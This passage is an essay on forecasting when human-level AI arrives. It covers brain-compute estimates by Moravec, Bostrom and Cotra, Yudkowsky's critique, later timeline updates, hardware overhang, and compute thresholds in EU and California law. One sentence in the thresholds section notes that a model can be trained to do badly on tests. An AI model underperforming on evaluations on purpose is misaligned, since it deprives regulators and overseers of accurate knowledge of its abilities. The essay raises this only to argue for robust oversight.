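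The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on a closely related problem for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, before a breakthrough on 15 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI's run took less than four days, but it began on 1 September, after the company's researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Such a rumour helps in deciding where to concentrate compute, because it suggests that the problem is within reach. It could have kept OpenAI from spreading the same agents over many problems they couldn't solve.

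If the cost of a fixed AI workload keeps falling by a factor of four each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a $5 million run would cost about $1,200 in six years.

In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about how prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers, so checking the proof took far less time than a human reading would have. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. The claim in the post's title is a reasonable guess,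 but nobody outside the company can check it without that figure.

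## How forecasts have used the brain comparison

Most people who estimated the brain's computing power wanted to know when machines would match it. They worked out how much compute a human-level AI would need, extended the trend in computer hardware, and read off the year in which the trend reached that amount. If hardware doubles at regular intervals,

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(compute needed ÷ compute available now)

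The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the computing requirement, so even a large mistake about the brain changes it relatively little. If hardware performance doubles every 18 months, an estimate of the requirement that is ten times too low makes the predicted date only five years too early.

### Moravec and Bostrom

In 1998, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, when an ordinary personal computer had a little over 100 MIPS. Closing that millionfold gap would take about 20 doublings. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s, so this would take between 20 and 40 years. He expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

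He based the date on the price of hardware. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within ten years. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use such a machine to do what any person could do. He thought human-level AI would make economic sense only when its hardware cost about $1,000.

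His calculation does not account for algorithmic progress separately, because he expected software to keep up with hardware. He had seen this happen in text recognition. When computers reached about 10 MIPS, programs appeared that could read most printed text, using letter shapes that programmers had described by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the same method with two estimates of the computing power required. The lower one, 10¹⁴ operations per second, was Moravec's. For the higher one, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about 6 doublings short of the lower figure and 17 short of the higher. If computer speed doubled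 every 12 to 18 months, hardware would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to it.

Unlike Moravec, Bostrom made a separate estimate for software. His "wild guess" was that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to copy its methods. Backpropagation, which today's language models use, was then the usual way to train neural networks, but Bostrom had little hope for it because it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons.

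In 2005 Bostrom added a note that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That was more than Moravec's figure for the brain, yet there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he clarified that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report used its lifetime, neural-network and evolution estimates of training compute to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 50% date depended heavily on her assumptions. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her aggressive settings gave 2040 and her conservative ones 2090. The forecast was still very influential. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, whose organisation had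 commissioned it, called it the most informative forecast he knew. When Epoch AI combined five forecasting models, it gave Cotra's half of the total weight.

Cotra accounted for algorithmic progress by assuming that the compute needed to train a given AI would halve every two to three years. Hernandez and Brown had found a faster rate in image recognition, where it halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet test improvements on a transformative AI. Such an AI might also need progress on several separate problems. Astral Codex Ten points out that she said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

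In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she no longer thought the AI had to do almost everything a remote worker can. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AIs would quickly produce better ones. Her estimate of the brain's computing power had little to do with the change.

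The Chinchilla result made training more efficient but, oddly, raised Cotra's estimate of the compute needed. She had fixed the size of the network by comparing it with the brain, and the result implied that a network of that size needs more data. One reader objected that a more efficient way to train AI was a strange reason to expect it to arrive later.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

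In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, Yudkowsky argues that the method fails whichever biological number it uses. He says the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Of these, only available compute follows a trend that people can extrapolate.

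The computing power needed to build a general AI falls as knowledge grows, while the computing power available rises. Somebody can build the AI once the available computing power meets the requirement. A count of the brain's operations shows only how much computing power evolution needed using very different methods, so it is little help in estimating how much is needed or available now.

Yudkowsky compares this with energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation in equally different ways, and that comparing operations seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how brains and future AIs compute.

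Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's treatment of algorithms against the past. If better methods had halved the compute needed every two to three years, a programmer using the methods of 2006 could have reproduced any AI of 2021 with about 50 times the compute it used. He found this absurd, because in 2006 deeper networks didn't work and wider ones gained little, so there was no standard way to turn much more compute into better results.

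Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report was more useful as a rough limit than as a prediction. It estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, and by then somebody would probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument in the dialogue, objecting that the limit holds only if the expensive route works. He suspected that GPT-style networks would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

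Karnofsky said he would be interested in a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts if AI improved steadily as it consumed more useful power, and if it had begun to match insects, and then people at vision, as its power use approached theirs. He thought compute roughly met these conditions. Others pointed out that AI researchers had partly copied the brain, so their designs might use compute in a similar way to the brain.

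Karnofsky also defended the record of brain-based forecasts, noting that when Moravec first made his forecast, most people thought human-level AI was nowhere in sight, and "a few decades" was a better guess. A reviewer of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* compared her framework to a climate model, because anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the forecast changes. This flexibility is useful, but it makes the framework hard to refute. One person who adjusted every input got a median forecast of about 2030.

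### How the arguments have held up

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten found that most of Cotra's assumptions had held. Companies kept buying more compute, AI kept improving as they did, and nobody had needed a completely new approach. Her largest error was assuming that algorithmic progress would be 30% a year, when it was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

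That difference alone can move the date by about a decade. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and one of Cotra's middle estimates for transformative AI was 3 × 10³⁴, or 100 billion times as much. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would produce that increase in 20 years, and growth of 10.7-fold would produce it in 11, which moves the date from 2040 to 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2040, partly because she didn't expect spending to keep rising so fast. In 2025 John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's 2023 successor to her model, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

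Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late and that the requirement would fall faster than she assumed. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also support his test of her rate against the past. At Cotra's rate, 2017 methods would need only about twice as much compute to match a model from two years later. But the older LSTMs needed 29 times as much compute as transformers even in a small experiment, and the gap widened with scale.

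Yudkowsky was less successful when he was specific. He didn't expect mixture-of-experts to lead to anything useful, but Kimi K2.6 and many other recent models use it. He offered it, though, as an example of the kind of advance that would upset Cotra's numbers if he was wrong. His guess that GPT-style networks would stall is harder to judge. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for almost three years after GPT-4, then improved quickly, and by late 2026 AI models had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. But these models also rely on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and his guess was about scaling up the exact GPT design.

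He had also expected that any AI built as late as 2040 would use some new approach. The models of 2026 are still large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and deep learning has so far produced results quickly. As Astral Codex Ten notes, his case for an early date allowed for this, because AI could come early either if deep learning produced results quickly or if somebody replaced it.

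No AI had met Epoch AI's standard for an employee by late 2026, so nobody can fully judge these forecasts yet. But even a nearly correct date would be weak evidence that an AI needs as much compute as a brain. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only about three years.

Moravec's hardware forecast was very accurate. By early 2023 a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain. But leading AI didn't come from machines like that. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts three months needs 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 130,000 times his figure for the brain. Moravec did foresee that large factory computers would train robots and that manufacturers would copy the results into smaller machines. He suggested that the factory computers might be 1,000 times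 as powerful as the robots' own. A computer that fast would take 32 years to complete the same training run.

If human-level AI arrives around 2030, it will show that growth in compute was a useful guide to AI progress over several decades, which many people doubted. That would not settle how many operations the brain performs or the minimum number an AI needs.

### Forecasts that leave out the brain

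Forecasters can now measure AI systems that do part of the work they want to predict. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expresses its requirement as an amount of effective compute, as Cotra did, but estimates that amount from how AI systems perform. One of its milestones is an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

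The group first set the requirement using METR's time horizons, which measure the coding tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the weakness of this method is that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be long enough. They prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extend the trend. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 3 after a year and 9 after two.

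In November 2026 the group brought its forecast forward sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

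| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods uses an estimate of the brain's computation, so an error in Carlsmith's figures wouldn't affect them. But they rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Lifland and colleagues also warn that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. If Tadepalli is right that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from extra compute for experiments, AI's share is smaller than they assume.

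### Hardware overhang

If the operations essential to intelligence need little compute, the world may already have enough hardware to run a huge number of human-level AIs and lack only the program. In that case there is a large hardware overhang. The number of AIs that could run as soon as someone wrote the program is roughly

copies = compute available ÷ running compute per copy

A data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 10²⁰ FLOP/s at peak. With enough memory, it could run 100,000 AIs that each need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, or 10 million that each need 10¹³.

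An overhang could make change very fast. Most new machines spread only as quickly as factories can build them, but people could copy the AI program onto existing computers. The copies could also start work on better algorithms immediately. If the program ran on ordinary PCs, governments would struggle to control who used it, and they would have had no warning because nobody would have needed to build a giant data centre.

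Yudkowsky's two lines suggest a reason to expect something slower. If the requirement falls gradually while hardware grows, the world's largest cluster can meet it first, and only one or two companies can build the AI at that point. If the compute needed for training keeps falling threefold a year, it takes more than six years before a cluster a thousandth of the size can train the AI too. Early programs also tend to use more compute than necessary. The chess program that could have matched Deep Blue on a desktop computer came almost 20 years after Deep Blue.

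A large overhang in training would therefore require a sudden jump, such as an algorithm that cuts the requirement a thousandfold in one step. The transformer is the nearest recent example, but it cut the requirement by a factor in the hundreds only at scales that developers reached years later. But Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that a company doesn't always need a record-breaking training run to take the lead. An overhang in the compute used to run AI is much more likely, because the cluster that trains the first human-level AI could probably run a great many copies of it.

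### Compute thresholds in law

A falling requirement also creates problems for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Its developer must publish information about the model, and large developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

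Both thresholds stay the same while algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, developers can match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with 10²⁵ FLOP about two years later. If it falls sixfold a year, they can do so in about 15 months. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were already below California's threshold. As budgets grow, more models also exceed the thresholds, including some that are no longer among the most capable. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a strong model that was trained efficiently and cover a weaker one that was trained with more compute.

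The count also leaves out extra running compute. The EU counts work that improves a model before release, such as generating training data, but not the computation users pay for afterwards. Extra running compute can partly replace training, as in Jones's Hex experiments, so a developer could stay under a threshold by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer.

Adding the compute used to run a model to the count would hardly help, because even a very large run uses little compute compared with training. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem may have taken about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a three-thousandth of California's threshold.

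There is still a good case for keeping the thresholds. Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before it begins, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Compute is also harder to disguise than ability, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a test but can't easily hide running thousands of chips for months. A high threshold spares universities and small companies the cost of complying. And if new abilities usually appear first in very large training runs, the law will cover many of the first models that have them, even if it doesn't cover smaller models that have the same abilities later.

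Lawmakers have also provided ways to correct the thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can designate a model that falls below it because of the model's abilities or number of users. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes.

Regulators can't keep covering the same abilities just by lowering the computing threshold. If the computation an ability requires falls threefold a year, the EU would have to reduce its threshold from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²² FLOP after five years. A thousand RTX 4090 gaming cards could perform that much computation in six days at full speed, so the law would apply to many small developers. To regulate an ability that takes so little computation, governments would need to test what models can do or control how people use them.
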